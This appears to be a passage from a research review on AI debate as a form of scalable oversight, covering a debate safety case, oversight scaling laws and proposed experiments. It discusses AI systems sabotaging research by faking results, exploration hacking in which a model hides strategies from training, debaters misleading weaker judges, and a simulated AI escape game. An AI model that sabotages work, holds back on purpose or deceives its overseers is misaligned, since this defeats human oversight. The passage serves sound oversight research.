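A developer could use debate just because it produces better reports, but relying on it for safety would require much more. Buhl and colleagues set out the requirements in May 2025 by sketching a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their hypothetical system does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and produces something like a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre. The safety case depends on four claims.

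The developer must first show that training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with a different policy. A flat reward curve is not enough, because a model might avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, a critic might never use a certain argument, to hide it from people. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. One of their ideas is to keep training the critic against a fixed proposer. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the critic was not avoiding better strategies.

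The published training runs do not establish this claim. DeepMind's debaters settled into fairly stable win rates, but two models that were stuck or holding back might do the same. Guan and Hou tried the protocol that Buhl and colleagues had in mind and saw little learning, though they say their results do not refute it.

The second claim is that debaters at equilibrium are wrong in at most a small fraction of cases. Nobody can check this directly on the hardest questions, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a procedure that would take an impossible amount of computation. It explores every argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge each line of argument. The developer must show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are mostly true.

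Theory has made the most progress here. The prover-estimator protocol was unpublished when Buhl and colleagues wrote, and Li and colleagues have since proved stronger guarantees for the same class of problems. But the guarantees cover only arguments that can survive small errors. If a proposer says that 50 of 99 papers support its conclusion, a single bad paper would overturn the majority, so the proposer loses under Li and colleagues' rules even if it is right. No one knows how many important questions have sturdier arguments. Judges' systematic errors are another gap, and Buhl and colleagues expected good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

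The third claim is that the system will not become much less accurate once it is in use. The plan is to hold debates about its answers and actions during deployment and keep retraining it on the results. None of the debate training runs described so far included a deployment stage, so this claim is untested.

Finally, the developer must show that the remaining errors cannot cause a disaster. Suppose the system takes 200 actions in a session, gets 1% of them wrong, and would need ten bad actions to carry out sabotage. It would make two errors on average, and if errors were independent, the chance of ten or more would be below 1 in 10,000. But this calculation would not hold for a system that saved its errors for one important session. Buhl and colleagues also limit the argument to settings where a few errors can do little damage, and they doubt these settings will include the most dangerous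 superhuman systems.

Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with the techniques available in 2025. The newer proofs strengthen part of the second claim, but the other three still lack the evidence they asked for.

### When the judge falls further behind

Debate also has to keep working as models become more capable than their judges. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied this with four games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent. One was a three-round debate, with the judge as overseer. The others were the party game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code, and a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from a company.

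They gave each model Elo ratings for its skill in each role. As in chess, the overseer's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two ratings:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal, and about 9% of the time when it is rated 400 points lower. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with the models' general capability, measured by how often people prefer each model's replies on the website Chatbot Arena.

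On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges, but they were not much better at misleading a judge when they debated each other. Results were similar on QuALITY and a logic dataset, but on a fourth dataset capability made little difference to judging or misleading. These results are encouraging for debate because they suggest that equally strong debaters largely cancel out each other's persuasiveness.

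The researchers used the fitted trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points above its overseer in general capability. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which the overseer checks a slightly stronger model, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each work 80% of the time succeed together only 64% of the time.

| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
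|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Elasky and colleagues cite this result as giving debate the highest success rate of the four games. But as Engels and colleagues point out, a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so debate's estimated success rate is only 1.7 percentage points better than guessing, and it gets closer to 50% as the gap widens. The comparison with the other games therefore doesn't support debate, and the estimate suggests that debate may fail when the judge is much weaker than the debaters.

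However, Engels and colleagues prompted models to deceive instead of training them to, so their result does not measure how trained debaters would perform. Their estimates also extrapolate from straight lines fitted to the models they tested. Training could change the result in either direction, because a judge might learn to assess arguments better and a debater might learn to exploit that judge.

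### Experiments that would separate the positions

The three positions predict different results in at least five experiments.

| Experiment | Debate is early | Debate has failed | Critics are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a weaker judge | Debate's lead grows until the judge can no longer follow | The critic exploits the judge and the lead disappears | A frozen critic gives the same lead |
| Use tasks without known answers | The lead survives | Persuasion beats sound argument | One ordinary critique does as well |
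| Compare with a well-built rubric grader | Debate wins where experts cannot check the work | The grader does as well for less | A grader that reads a critique does as well |
| Train the critic or freeze it | Only the trained critic keeps up with the proposer | Neither gives a lasting benefit | Training adds little |
| Relax the critic's word limit with a better judge | Longer critiques help | The critic dominates again | Longer critiques help even without training |

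The effect of a weaker judge has been partly tested, with mixed results. DeepMind weakened a competent judge by taking away its time to think, and that judge benefited more from an extra round of debate, as supporters would expect. Elasky and colleagues used less capable models as judges and found that debate did not help those below a certain level of capability. Even when these judges checked an argument instead of summarising it, they made basic arithmetic mistakes. The findings may not conflict, because the two studies weakened the judge in different ways. A better test would train the same debaters against several judges of decreasing ability and look for the point where debate stops helping.

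The evidence on whether to train the critic conflicts more directly. DeepMind's preliminary runs favoured a trained critic, while Arcadia's best-of-N tests found no clear benefit from a stronger one. DeepMind has given few details of its runs, and Arcadia could not test whether a proposer would learn over time which errors a frozen critic misses. Two long runs with the same models and questions, one with a trained critic and one with a frozen critic, could settle much of the disagreement.

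None of the debate training runs described so far used a tailored rubric grader as the baseline. Ye and Benton's research-planning task would suit this comparison. Training directly on the expert's scores raised Claude Haiku's results by 18 points on a 100-point scale. A grader with a plain prompt recovered about 7 of those points, and a repeatedly retrained grader recovered all 18. Debate would have to gain clearly more than 7 points to justify its extra cost, and close to 18 to match the retrained grader.

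Debate could still be worthwhile if it gained less than 18 points, because the retrained grader needed on the order of 10,000 expert gradings. If people did that grading instead of a model, at half an hour per plan, it would take them about 5,000 hours. A developer with few experts might do better with a debate that gained 12 points without any expert grading.

The same task could show whether debate keeps its lead without known answers, which no published training run has tested. Random variation in the expert's scores would matter little. In Ye and Benton's story-writing task, repeated scores for the same story typically differed from their average by 4 or 5 points, but averaging over the 150 test prompts would reduce this error to less than half a point. The greater risk is that a trained debater learns arguments that fool the stronger model too, so people would also need to examine a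 sample of the work closely.

Nobody has reported testing whether a better judge would make the word limit unnecessary. DeepMind tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. At 150, the critic began using bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, though the proposer's accuracy held steady.
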